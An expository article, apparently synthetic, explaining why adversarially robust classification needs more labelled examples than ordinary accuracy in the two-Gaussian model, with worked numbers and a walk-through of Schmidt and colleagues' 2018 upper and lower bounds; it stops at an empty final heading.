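# How many more labelled examples does robust classification need? Lower bounds from the two-Gaussian model

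## What does it mean to say that robustness needs more examples?

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as the name of an animal to a photograph. An algorithm learns the rule from labelled examples, and people usually judge it by how often it errs on new inputs of the same kind. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier err. Many classifiers that make few mistakes on ordinary inputs err on nearly every input after such a change. One proposed reason is that a training set may be large enough to produce an accurate classifier but too small to produce a robust one, whose answers stay correct under every allowed change. The two-Gaussian model, a classification problem with two overlapping clouds of points, is simple enough that mathematicians can prove how many examples accuracy and robustness each require.

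### Small changes to every coordinate

Szegedy and co-workers were the first to observe the effect in deep neural networks, according to *Lecture 11* (2018), the notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues for an MIT course. The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph of a panda and shifted every pixel value up or down by 0.007, the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, gave them different labels and classified the altered copy as a gibbon, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes.

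An image with d pixel values is a point in d-dimensional space. A "small change" is usually defined by an L-infinity budget, written ε, which lets the adversary change every coordinate at once, each by at most ε. (The L-infinity norm of a vector is the size of its largest entry.) The allowed inputs fill a box around the original point, with sides of length 2ε. The limit on each coordinate stays the same as d grows, but the combined effect of d tiny changes can grow in proportion to d. This observation is the core of Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples.

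### The two-Gaussian model

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied the problem in a simplified model. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input x drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean yθ and covariance σ²I. One class is therefore centred at θ and the other at −θ, and each coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation σ.

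"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" takes the Euclidean length of θ to be about √d, so a typical coordinate of θ has size about 1, and the budget ε is a fraction of 1. The difficulty then depends on the noise σ, which the main results take to be a constant times d^(1/4). This is a lot of noise per coordinate. With d = 10,000 and σ = 10, a rule that looks at one coordinate with mean ±1 errs 46% of the time, so an accurate classifier has to combine weak evidence from thousands of coordinates. A perturbation of 0.5 is too small to notice in any one coordinate, because it is a twentieth of the noise there.

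A trained classifier in this model has two error rates. Its standard error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh, unperturbed example. Its robust error is the probability that at least one allowed perturbation of a fresh example causes a mislabelling. The robust error can never be smaller than the standard error, because leaving the input alone is an allowed perturbation, but it can be far larger. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested a network that correctly labelled 96.4% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, and found that an attack with a budget of 8/255 cut its accuracy to zero.

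A robust error of one half counts as having learned nothing, because a rule that labels every input +1 has the same error. That rule is right on half of the examples, and no perturbation can change its answer.

Sample complexity is the number n of labelled examples a learner needs to reach a stated error, say 1%. The learner sees n labelled points but does not know θ. Anyone who knew θ could write down a good rule without a single example, so a claim that every learning algorithm needs many examples must concern performance across many possible values of θ. For their lower bound, Schmidt and colleagues draw θ at random and average the error over the draws.

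### The robust error of a linear rule

Both errors have exact formulas for linear rules. A linear rule has a weight w_i for each coordinate, computes the score ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and predicts the sign of the score. It classifies an example correctly when the score has the same sign as the true label y, so that y⟨w, x⟩ is positive.

Now let the adversary add a perturbation δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε. The score in favour of the true label becomes

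y⟨w, x⟩ + y(w₁δ₁ + … + w_d δ_d).

Each term in the second bracket involves one coordinate only, so the adversary can treat the coordinates separately. The most harmful choice for coordinate i is to move it by the full ε against the sign of its weight, or in symbols δ_i = −yε·sign(w_i). That move costs the true label ε|w_i|. Summed over all coordinates the loss is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |w_d| is the L1 norm of the weights. The rule therefore withstands every allowed perturbation of x exactly when

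y⟨w, x⟩ > ε‖w‖₁.

What remains is to find how often this holds. Since x is yθ plus Gaussian noise, y⟨w, x⟩ has a normal distribution with mean ⟨w, θ⟩ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length of w. Write Q(t) for the upper tail of the standard normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The probability that y⟨w, x⟩ falls short of ε‖w‖₁ is then

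**robust error = Q( (⟨w, θ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) ).**

Carmon and colleagues give the same expression in different notation. Setting ε = 0 removes the adversary and leaves the standard error, Q(⟨w, θ⟩ / (σ‖w‖₂)). Multiplying w by a positive number changes neither error, so only the direction of w matters.

The L1 norm appears because the budget is an L-infinity budget. In general, a perturbation of limited size can change a linear score by at most the limit times the "dual norm" of the weights, and the dual of the L-infinity norm is the L1 norm. If the budget instead limited the Euclidean length of δ to ε, the loss would be ε‖w‖₂, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), which also works with a two-Gaussian task, uses that inequality at the same point in its proof of the robust error of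 linear rules. Under a Euclidean budget the loss, measured in units of the noise in the score, is ε/σ for every rule. Under an L-infinity budget it is ε‖w‖₁/(σ‖w‖₂), which ranges from ε/σ for a rule that uses a single coordinate up to ε√d/σ for one that weights all coordinates equally.

The worst perturbation is also the same for every example of a class, because it depends on the weights and the label but not on x. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear rule (logistic regression) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of digit images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The rule misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered images and 99% after each image was given the worst perturbation for its class with ε = 0.25.

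### A robust rule exists

Could the adversary in the two-Gaussian model simply be too strong for any rule? Take θ = (1, …, 1) and use the class mean itself as the weights, w = θ. Then ⟨w, θ⟩ = d, ‖w‖₁ = d and ‖w‖₂ = √d, and the formula gives

robust error = Q( (1 − ε)√d / σ ).

This robust error is tiny for any fixed ε below 1 once √d is large compared with σ. With d = 10,000, σ = 10 and ε = 0.5, the score in favour of the true label averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000. The adversary can lower the score by 5,000, which leaves the average five standard deviations above zero and the robust error at about 3 in 10 million. Random changes of the same size would have almost no effect. If each coordinate moved up or down by 0.5 at random, most of the changes would cancel and the score would typically move by about 50.

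When θ is the all-ones vector and ε = 1, the adversary can subtract the whole class mean from every input, so the two clouds coincide and no rule has a robust error below one half. For ε < 1, the formula above is an upper bound on the robust error of the rule w = θ for every θ of length √d, not only the all-ones vector, because the L1 norm of θ is at most d.

A good robust rule therefore exists, and it also minimises the standard error, but it is difficult to find from data. A learner can know enough about θ for a low standard error and still know far too little for a low robust error. With d = 10,000, σ = 10, ε = 0.5 and θ = (1, …, 1) as before, suppose a learner has chosen weights of +1 and −1 but has the wrong sign in 35% of the coordinates. Then ⟨w, θ⟩ is 6,500 − 3,500 = 3,000, which is three standard deviations above zero, and the standard error is about 0.1%. The adversary can still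 subtract 5,000, because wrong weights add as much to ‖w‖₁ as right ones. That puts the average two standard deviations below zero, and the robust error is about 98%.

### The question of 2018

By 2018 researchers had proposed many defences, meaning methods for making classifiers resist perturbations. Some worked on simple datasets such as MNIST, but on harder images robust accuracy remained far below standard accuracy. Explanations mostly concerned the classifiers or the geometry of the input space. Some researchers pointed to the discontinuity of neural networks, Goodfellow and his colleagues to their near-linearity, and others to high dimension itself. Schmidt and colleagues pointed out that most work on defences assumed that a dataset large enough for good standard accuracy was also large enough for good robust accuracy. It was unclear whether this was true. If it was false, a sound method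 could fail for lack of data, and a cleverer method might not help.

In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Schmidt and colleagues ask whether a dataset that is good enough for learning a good classifier also suffices for learning a robust one. They had reason to doubt it, because a network they had trained to be robust fitted the CIFAR-10 training images but failed under attack on about half of the test images. Existing theory was of little help, since most of it either studied a given classifier or assumed unlimited data.

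In the two-Gaussian model, when σ is a suitably small constant times d^(1/4), a single labelled example is enough, with high probability, to learn a rule with standard error of at most 1%. But to reach a robust error of at most 1% under a fixed budget ε of at most 1/4, any learning algorithm needs on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

"Of order √d" means that, for large d, the required number of examples stays between two fixed multiples of √d, so quadrupling the dimension roughly doubles the number required. Those multiples may be large or small, so we can't work out from the growth rate alone how many pictures to collect for images the size of CIFAR-10's, which have 3,072 colour values each.

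"Up to a logarithm" admits some slack between what the authors could prove from each side. With c and c′ standing for constants that do not depend on d, their two bounds on the necessary n are

c·ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′·ε²√d.

The upper bound is a number of examples with which a particular method succeeds, and the lower bound is a number below which every method provably fails. The two differ by a factor of log d, which grows much more slowly than √d. As d goes from 10,000 to 1,000,000, √d rises from 100 to 1,000 while the natural logarithm of d rises only from 9.2 to 13.8, so the lower bound still grows with d. The factor can still matter a good deal for a particular dataset. At d = 10,000, dividing √d by the logarithm reduces it from 100 to 11.

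## Why is one example enough for ordinary accuracy but not for robust accuracy?

A learner in the two-Gaussian model would do well to use the class mean θ as its weights, but it only ever sees noisy copies of θ. Each labelled example supplies one copy. The input x is yθ plus noise, and y² = 1, so the product yx is θ plus noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The sample-mean classifier averages these copies. Its weights are

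w = (y₁x₁ + … + y_n x_n)/n = θ + g,

and it labels a new input by the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. The entries of the error g are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation σ/√n. With a single example w is simply yx, and each weight is as noisy as the data. Schmidt and colleagues use this one classifier to prove both the one-example result and the upper bound of order √d.

### Accuracy from one noisy copy

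With d = 10,000, θ = (1, …, 1), σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, training on one example makes every weight 1 plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 5. (Here σ is half its value in the earlier examples, because σ = 10 would leave a standard classification error of about 16% after one training example.) About 42% of the weights have the wrong sign, and the angle between w and θ is about 79 degrees.

The rule is very accurate all the same. Write the weight in coordinate i as 1 + 5a_i, and the same coordinate of a new input, multiplied by its label, as 1 + 5b_i, where a_i and b_i are independent standard normal variables. The score in favour of the true label is the sum over all coordinates of

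(1 + 5a_i)(1 + 5b_i) = 1 + 5a_i + 5b_i + 25a_i b_i.

The ones add up to 10,000. The other terms are equally likely to be positive or negative, so they mostly cancel, and a sum of 10,000 of them is typically only √10,000 = 100 times as large as a single term. The 5a_i terms and the 5b_i terms therefore each add up to about 500 in size, and the 25a_i b_i terms to about 2,500. Once the learner has fixed w, the scores of new examples have a mean of about 10,000 and a standard deviation σ‖w‖₂ of about 2,550. A mistake requires a score at least 3.9 standard deviations below the mean, so the standard classification error is about 0.004%.

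In d dimensions the signal is d and the largest noise term is about σ²√d, so their ratio is about √d/σ². This ratio stays constant as d grows if σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4). The 2018 results use this unusual noise level because it is the most noise, up to a constant factor, that a learner with one example can tolerate.

Theorem 4 of Schmidt and colleagues is the formal version of the one-example result, for the rule w = yx and ‖θ‖₂ = √d. Corollary 19 supplies the constant in front of d^(1/4) for any target error β. It requires

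σ ≤ d^(1/4) / (5√(ln(1/β))),

and the guarantee then holds with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−d/(8(σ² + 1))) over the draw of the training example. Solving for β gives an error bound of exp(−√d/(25σ²)), which goes to zero as d grows if σ stays fixed. For β = 1% and d = 10,000 the condition is σ ≤ 0.93, so the corollary doesn't cover σ = 5. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. By a direct calculation with the error formula for linear rules, a typical single example gives a standard error of 1% or less up to σ ≈ 6.5.

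*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) gives a similar theorem for a more general Gaussian model, with a linear rule that adds a constant to the score. In that model, two labelled examples are enough for 1% error, again with σ of order d^(1/4) and d sufficiently large.

General-purpose learning theory would not have predicted such small numbers. A standard bound for linear classifiers depends on the length of the inputs divided by their distance from the decision boundary, called the margin. In this model the inputs have length of order d^(3/4), nearly all of it noise, while the margin is at most of order √d. Schmidt and colleagues point out that such a bound would require a number of examples that grows with d even for standard accuracy, so it would not show the gap between standard and robust accuracy. The one-example result uses the fact that the noise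 is independent across coordinates and cancels.

### The same weights under attack

The adversary can subtract ε‖w‖₁ from the score, and the noise in the weights adds up in ‖w‖₁ instead of cancelling. In the example, the average size of a weight is about 4.07, so ‖w‖₁ is about 40,700, while ‖θ‖₁ is 10,000. With ε = 0.5, the adversary can subtract about 20,300 from scores that average 10,000. This puts the average score four standard deviations below zero, so the robust error is above 99.9%.

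If the weights were exactly θ, the adversary could subtract only 5,000. The other 15,300 or so comes from errors in the weights. These errors do little harm on an ordinary input because the noise in the input is independent of the noise in the weights, so their effects largely cancel across coordinates. The adversary, who knows w, moves every coordinate in the harmful direction, including the 42% where the weight has the wrong sign. In those coordinates, the attack shifts the input towards the mean of its own class, but the classifier treats the shift as evidence for the other class.

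Noise is also close to the worst case for ‖w‖₁, which is at most √d‖w‖₂ and reaches that value when all weights have equal size. Independent Gaussian noise spreads the length of w evenly enough over the coordinates that ‖w‖₁ reaches about 80% of this maximum. Carmon and colleagues similarly prove that when the mean is the all-ones vector and the classifier is trained partly on guessed labels, ‖w‖₁ is with high probability at least a constant fraction of √d‖w‖₂.

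A single example gives some protection against weaker attacks. In the example, the one-example rule has a calculated robust error of about 1% at ε = 0.1 and 50% at ε ≈ 0.25. This protection shrinks as the dimension rises. When noise dominates the weights, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8σd (0.8 is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable). The adversary can then reduce the signal d by about 0.8εσd, which exceeds the signal once ε is larger than about 1.25/σ. With σ proportional to d^(1/4), the largest ε that the rule can withstand falls like d^(−1/4).

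### Averaging more examples

Averaging n examples divides the noise in every weight by √n. The adversary can then subtract about 0.8εσd/√n, as long as noise still dominates, and this is less than the signal d when

n > 0.64·ε²σ².

Since σ² is proportional to √d, the required n is proportional to ε²√d. The factor is ε² because doubling the adversary's budget means the learner must halve the noise in its weights, which takes four times as many examples.

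The table shows how the worked example changes as n increases. Its entries were calculated with the robust-error formula for a typical draw of the training examples, not taken from a paper. The mean score is about 10,000 in every row.

| Examples (n) | Adversary can subtract | Standard deviation of score | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,300 | 2,550 | 0.004% | above 99.9% |
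| 2 | 14,700 | 1,840 | 0.000003% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 9,800 | 1,220 | practically 0 | 43% |
| 10 | 7,500 | 940 | practically 0 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 6,100 | 750 | practically 0 | 0.00001% |
| w = θ | 5,000 | 500 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

With two examples, the learner makes about three mistakes per hundred million ordinary inputs, but the adversary can make it misclassify more than 99% of inputs. The learner can't detect this weakness from its standard error. With ten examples, about a quarter of the weights still have the wrong sign, but these weights are now small, and the robust error is below 1%. The total error in the learner's estimate of θ has to be small enough for the signal to outweigh the attack, but the estimate doesn't have to be accurate in every coordinate.

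Theorem 5 of Schmidt and colleagues is the general statement, and Corollary 22 gives its constants. Suppose ‖θ‖₂ = √d and σ ≤ d^(1/4)/32. Then, with the same probability as in Corollary 19, the sample-mean classifier has a robust error of at most 1% if

- n ≥ 1, for ε ≤ d^(−1/4)/4;
- n ≥ 64ε²√d, for ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4.

At d = 10,000, this means one example is enough for budgets up to ε = 0.025, but ε = 0.1 requires 64 examples and ε = 0.25 requires 400. The requirement jumps from 1 to 4 at ε = 0.025, where the two cases meet, because of rounding in the proof.

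### How the proof works

The robust-error formula contains three quantities that depend on the weights: ⟨w, θ⟩, ‖w‖₂ and ‖w‖₁. The proof shows that the inner product is rarely much smaller than expected and that the two norms are rarely much larger.

Begin with the Euclidean length. The error vector g has a typical length of σ√(d/n), and the length of a Gaussian vector in many dimensions seldom strays far from its typical value. By the triangle inequality, ‖w‖₂ is at most ‖θ‖₂ + ‖g‖₂. Together these facts give

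‖w‖₂ ≤ (1 + 2σ/√n)·√d,

except with probability e^(−d/2).

The inner product is easier to bound because ⟨w, θ⟩ = ‖θ‖₂² + ⟨g, θ⟩ is a single normal variable with mean d and standard deviation σ√(d/n). By a standard normal tail bound, it is at least d(1 − 1/(2√n)) with probability at least 1 − exp(−d/(8σ²)).

Dividing one bound by the other gives the inner product of θ with the weights after scaling them to length one:

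⟨w, θ⟩/‖w‖₂ ≥ √d·(2√n − 1)/(2√n + 4σ).

The standard classification error is at most exp(−t²/(2σ²)), where t is the right-hand side of this inequality. With n = 1 and σ large, t is about √d/(4σ), so the exponent is about −d/(32σ⁴). This is constant when σ is proportional to d^(1/4), which is again the noise level in Theorem 4.

For robust accuracy the proof must also deal with ‖w‖₁. It uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ‖w‖₁ ≤ √d‖w‖₂, which holds for any vector whatever. After scaling, then, the adversary can subtract at most ε√d. The robust error is at most β as long as

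ε ≤ (2√n − 1)/(2√n + 4σ) − σ√(2 ln(1/β))/√d.

The first fraction measures how well w lines up with θ, and the last term accounts for the noise in the new input. If σ is much larger than √n, the fraction is about √n/(2σ), so n must be at least of order ε²σ². Corollary 22 follows from substituting n = 64ε²√d, σ ≤ d^(1/4)/32 and β = 1% and checking that the inequality holds.

Using Cauchy–Schwarz loosens the bound only slightly, and it lets the proof cover every θ of length √d. For small ε, the bound requires about ε²σ² examples, while the robust error for the all-ones mean actually crosses 50% at about 0.64ε²σ² examples.

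### Generous constants

The other steps are much looser. For n = 1 in the worked example, the proof bounds ‖w‖₂ above by 1,100, although it is about 510, and bounds ⟨w, θ⟩ below by 5,000, although it is almost always between 8,500 and 11,500. The resulting bound on the standard error is 66%, compared with the true 0.004%. The inequality for ε holds for any σ, so it applies to the worked example even though Corollary 22 does not (the corollary would require σ ≤ 0.31 and ε ≤ 0.25). Solving the inequality for n shows that about 400 examples guarantee a robust error of 1%, although the table shows that ten are enough.

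For d = 10,000, σ = 0.31 and ε = 0.25, which are within the corollary's range, the corollary gives 400 examples as sufficient. But each coordinate of a single example has noise of only 0.31, so w is already close to θ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound puts the robust error after one example at practically zero. If σ is exactly d^(1/4)/32, ε = 0.25 and θ is the all-ones vector, one example leaves a robust error below 50% until d is about 600 million. The factor 1/32 was a convenience for the proof. The gap between ordinary and robust accuracy appears at moderate dimensions only if σ is larger than d^(1/4)/32, which is why the worked example uses σ = 5.

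Carmon and colleagues analyse the same classifier with sharper estimates and a variable noise level. In the notation used here, their Proposition 1 shows that σ⁴/d examples are enough for an expected standard error of at most 1/3, and 4ε²σ² examples are enough for an expected robust error of at most 0.1%. Both results require ε²d/σ² to exceed some constant and ε to be below 1/2. The worked example is at the edge of that range, and there 4ε²σ² is 25 examples. The calculation behind the table gives 12 for the same 0.1% target, so the guarantee is within a factor of about two of the calculated number.

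The ratio of robust to standard sample requirements also depends on the noise. Doubling σ multiplies the number of examples needed for standard accuracy by sixteen but the number for robust accuracy by only four, so the ratio is smaller for very noisy data. The ratio also shrinks when there is very little noise, because standard accuracy still needs at least one example while the robust requirement keeps falling. It is largest in between, at σ of order d^(1/4), which is the setting Schmidt and colleagues chose. They call this choice a simplification and note that one could also study a model in which standard accuracy needs more than one example.

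### A hundred times as many coordinates

Repeating the calculation with d = 1,000,000 shows the √d growth without loose constants. The worked example has σ² = 25, which is √d/4, and keeping that relation at the larger d gives σ² = 250, or σ ≈ 15.8. A single example still produces an accurate rule, which misclassifies about 0.003% of unperturbed examples. But the weights now average about 12.6 in absolute value, so with ε = 0.5 the adversary can subtract 6.3 million from scores that average 1 million.

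The robust error crosses 50% when the most the adversary can subtract from the score equals the average score. For the all-ones mean, this happens when the average absolute value of the weights is 1/ε, which is 2 here. That average depends only on the noise remaining in each weight, σ/√n, and equals 2 when the noise is about 2.3. The crossing is therefore at n = σ²/5.25, which is 4.8 for d = 10,000 and 48 for d = 1,000,000, so a hundred times as many coordinates require ten times as many examples.

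For a robust error of 1%, the number of examples needed grows more slowly over the same range, from 10 to 60. At the lower dimension, the noise in new inputs is still large relative to the signal, so beyond the examples needed to offset the attack, the learner needs extra ones to keep the average score safely above zero. These extra examples matter less as d grows. At d = 1,000,000, the robust error drops from 96% with 40 examples to 0.6% with 60, and in still higher dimensions the number needed for 1% error also approaches σ²/5.25. These figures are for the sample-mean classifier. Other rules can need somewhat fewer examples, but the lower bound limits the reduction to a factor of order log d.

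### Inputs or labels?

The additional examples only average out the noise in w, and to do that the learner needs to know which cloud each input came from. After one labelled example, it can nearly always tell. In the worked example at d = 10,000, the one-example rule could label ten new unlabelled inputs with a better than 99.9% chance of getting all ten right. Averaging those inputs with the guessed labels would give essentially the same weights as ten labelled examples, and so a robust error of about 0.4%.

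*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) proves that this works in general. If ‖θ‖₂ = √d and σ ≤ d^(1/4)/32, one labelled example and a constant times ε²√d unlabelled inputs are enough, with high probability, for a robust error of at most 1%. Carmon and colleagues reach the same conclusion for their version of the model, with 288ε²σ² unlabelled inputs in place of 4ε²σ² labelled examples. The constant is larger partly because they allow the first classifier to be wrong on a third of the inputs. Correct guesses still outnumber wrong ones, so the average still points towards θ, and more inputs can make up for the weaker signal.

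## Why can no learning algorithm avoid the extra examples?

The sample-mean classifier is weak under attack because its weights are noisy. Schmidt and colleagues proved that other ways of learning from the same n labelled examples can't help much, including setting small weights to zero or training a neural network on perturbed inputs. By their Theorem 6, if σ = c₁d^(1/4) and n is at most c₂ε²√d/log d, where c₁ and c₂ are constants, then every learning algorithm has an average robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is close to random guessing when d is large.

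The proof applies to every learning algorithm because it is based on how much information n examples can provide about θ. It shows that the adversary can cancel all of that information.

### A random class mean

In the theorem, a learning algorithm is any function that takes n labelled examples and returns a rule for labelling inputs. One such function ignores the examples and always returns the rule sign(⟨θ₀, x⟩) for some fixed vector θ₀. This works very well if θ happens to equal θ₀, so the bound has to concern an average over θ.

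Schmidt and colleagues draw θ from a prior that makes its d coordinates independent standard normal variables. The length of θ is almost always within 3 of √d, so the setting is close to the earlier one with ‖θ‖₂ = √d. They average the robust error over the draws of θ, the training set and the fresh example. The learning algorithm may use the prior, the noise σ and the budget ε, but it is not given θ.

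The main step of the proof reverses the order of this averaging. Instead of drawing θ first, one can draw the training set first and then draw θ from its distribution given those examples, without changing the average. The learner's rule depends only on the training set, so it is now fixed while θ is still random.

### What the examples reveal about θ

Let z̄ be the weight vector of the sample-mean classifier, the average of the n noisy copies of θ. Before seeing any data, the learner knows only that coordinate i of θ has mean 0 and variance 1. The data add a measurement z̄_i whose noise has variance σ²/n. By Bayes' rule, θ_i given the data is again normal, with

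mean m_i = n/(σ² + n) · z̄_i and variance σ²/(σ² + n).

The vector m is the posterior mean. It points in the same direction as z̄ but is shorter, because a noisy measurement should move the learner only a little from the prior. (The printed proof defines z̄ as the sum of the copies, which is a slip. The formulas need the average.)

In the larger example from before, d = 1,000,000 and σ² = 250. If the learner gets two labelled examples, the factor n/(σ² + n) is 2/252, or about 0.008, and the variance of each θ_i falls from 1 to 0.992, so the examples remove less than 1% of the uncertainty about any single coordinate.

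A fresh input x is yθ plus noise, and θ is m plus an unknown remainder. For a fixed training set, an input of class +1 therefore has a Gaussian distribution with mean m, and an input of class −1 has one with mean −m. The uncertainty about θ adds to the noise, so each coordinate of x has variance

s² = σ² + σ²/(σ² + n),

which is 250.99 in the example. As far as the learner can tell, the two clouds are centred at m and −m.

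The posterior mean m is a long vector, although each of its coordinates is small. In the example its length is about 89, or 5.6 times s, so the rule sign(⟨m, x⟩) mislabels only about one unperturbed input in a hundred million. A typical coordinate is smaller than 0.1, and the largest of the million is usually about 0.44. Standard accuracy depends on the length of m, but an adversary with an L-infinity budget only needs every coordinate to be small.

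### Both classes at the origin

Suppose no coordinate of m is larger than ε in absolute value. The adversary can then subtract m from every input of class +1 and add m to every input of class −1. Both classes now have the same distribution, a Gaussian centred at the origin with variance s² in each coordinate.

Let p be the probability that the learner's rule assigns the label +1 to a point from this distribution. The rule errs with probability 1 − p on class +1 and with probability p on class −1. The classes are equally likely, so the error is

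½(1 − p) + ½p = ½.

The calculation depends on the rule only through p, which cancels, so the result is the same for a linear rule, a deep network or a lookup table. Another perturbation may cause more errors, so the robust error for this training set is at least one half.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that a good robust rule exists. After the attack, the true class means are θ − m and −(θ − m), which in the example are almost as far apart as θ and −θ were, so anyone who knew θ could still separate the two clouds. The learner can't, because given the training data, θ = m + u and θ = m − u are equally likely for every vector u. If θ = m + u, the attack leaves class +1 centred at u and class −1 centred at −u. If θ = m − u, the centres are swapped, so a rule with 1% error under this attack in one case has 99% error in the other.

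### The largest of d coordinates

We still need to find how often all coordinates of m are within the budget. Over random draws of θ and the training set, each coordinate of z̄ has variance 1 + σ²/n, where the 1 comes from θ and the σ²/n from noise. Multiplying z̄ by n/(σ² + n) gives m, so each coordinate of m has variance n/(σ² + n). This is the part of the prior variance of 1 that the data explain, and the remaining σ²/(σ² + n) is unexplained.

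Whenever some coordinate of m exceeds ε, the proof simply counts the error as zero. The result is Theorem 11 of Schmidt and colleagues:

**average robust error ≥ ½ · P( √(n/(σ² + n)) · ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε ),**

where v is a vector of d independent standard normal variables and ‖v‖∞ is the size of its largest entry. The inequality contains no unspecified constants and holds for every d, n, ε and σ > 0.

A standard normal variable exceeds t in absolute value with probability at most exp(−t²/2). Among d such variables, the expected number beyond t is therefore at most d·exp(−t²/2), which equals one at t = √(2 ln d). The largest absolute value among them is usually near √(2 ln d). For d = 1,000,000, √(2 ln d) is about 5.3, and the largest absolute value is typically about 5.0.

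Corollary 23 leaves a margin of safety and uses twice this value, √(8 ln d). If n is at most ε²σ²/(8 ln d), then

√(n/(σ² + n)) ≤ √(n/σ²) ≤ ε/√(8 ln d),

so all coordinates of m are within the budget as long as ‖v‖∞ is at most √(8 ln d). Any one entry of v breaks this limit with probability at most exp(−4 ln d) = d^(−4). The probability that at least one of the d entries does so is at most d^(−3), which is smaller than 1/d. Therefore

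**average robust error ≥ ½(1 − 1/d) whenever n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 ln d).**

The original tail calculation has a stray square root in one line, so a similar calculation by Carmon and colleagues is easier to follow. Setting σ = c₁d^(1/4) turns the condition into n ≤ (c₁²/8)·ε²√d/ln d, which is Theorem 6. The constant 8 is larger than necessary, since the same argument with 4 still gives ½(1 − 1/d).

The lower bound depends on ε and σ in the same way as the number of examples sufficient for the sample-mean classifier. They differ only in the logarithm, which comes from requiring the adversary to cancel even the largest coordinate of m. If one coordinate in a million is slightly above ε, the proof no longer applies, even though the learner gains almost nothing because a fresh input has far more noise than that in every coordinate. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019)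 makes this criticism and reports that an exact calculation, which includes the noise, closes the gap.

The table shows how loose the proof's bound is. Its entries use ε = 0.5 and σ² = √d/4, as in the earlier examples, with θ drawn from the prior.

| Dimension (d) | Largest n covered by Corollary 23 | Largest n for which Theorem 11 gives an error of at least 45% | n at which the sample-mean classifier's robust error falls to about 50% |
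|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none | none | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | none | 2 | 47 |
| 100,000,000 | 4 | 16 | 470 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 33 | 135 | 4,700 |

At d = 10,000, neither result excludes an algorithm that learns a robust rule from a single example. The lower bound rules this out only in much higher dimensions. From there, the bound grows about eightfold for each hundredfold increase in d, and this factor slowly approaches ten, the factor for pure √d growth.

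### What the theorem covers

The bound limits what any algorithm can learn from a given number of examples, so faster computers or better training methods don't weaken it. It also applies to algorithms that make random choices, because each of these amounts to a random pick among deterministic algorithms, and the bound holds for every one of them. Schmidt and colleagues add that the same difficulty applies to more complicated data if they can "simulate" the Gaussian model. A method that learned robust rules from few examples on all such data would also do so on the two Gaussians, which the theorem rules out.

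In the theorem, the learner has only the n labelled examples. Unlabelled inputs would give the learner more information about θ, and the coordinates of m could then exceed ε. The theorem is therefore compatible with the results on guessed labels by Uesato and colleagues and by Carmon and colleagues, and with a similar result in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019).

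The bound concerns robust error averaged over θ, so every algorithm must have at least one θ for which its robust error is no smaller than that average. The bound need not hold for each individual θ, since an algorithm that always returns sign(⟨θ₀, x⟩) can beat it when θ = θ₀. Schmidt and colleagues read their result as a limit on algorithms that work for all or most values of θ. The pairing of m + u with m − u supports the word "most", because it shows that for any training set whose posterior mean is within the budget, at most half of the possible θ, weighted by their probability given the data, can have a robust error below one half.

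An algorithm with better prior information about θ could succeed with fewer examples. In the proof, the algorithm's only prior information is that the coordinates are independent standard normal variables. If it also had the sign of each coordinate, for instance, the posterior mean would have large coordinates before any data arrived, and the adversary could no longer cancel them.

No theorem of this kind can prove that every algorithm has an average robust error above one half, because the rule that labels every input +1 is wrong only half the time, even on perturbed inputs. But that rule is also useless on ordinary inputs. Schmidt and colleagues leave open whether a classifier that is accurate on ordinary inputs, but has too few examples to be robust, must be vulnerable on almost every input. The sample-mean classifier is vulnerable in this way at least in the earlier examples, where its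 robust error exceeds 99% when n is small.

### How others restate it

Later authors sometimes state the result more strongly than the 2018 proof allows. Uesato and colleagues keep the logarithm but don't mention the prior when they write that any algorithm needs at least c₁ε²√d/log d samples. This is correct for the worst θ or for an average over θ, but not for a single fixed θ.

In the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics*, Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023) leave out both the prior and the logarithm. They state that the sample-mean classifier needs n = Ω(√d) examples, meaning at least some constant times √d. They use the familiar comparison of the signal with what the adversary gains from noise in the weights. This argument is sound for the sample-mean classifier with a fixed θ, and it needs no logarithm. It doesn't rule out a different algorithm that needs fewer examples, and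 ruling that out is the harder part of the 2018 result.

Other restatements extend the bound. Carmon and colleagues write the noise as σ² = √(n₀d), where n₀ is roughly the number of labelled examples that a learner needs for standard accuracy. The lower bound then becomes

n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀)/(8 ln d).

When n₀ = 1, this is the original setting. For larger n₀, the factor multiplying n₀ is a lower bound on how many times more examples robustness requires. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* gives a bound of the same form, ε²√d/log d, for its more general Gaussian model.

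### One perturbation for every learner

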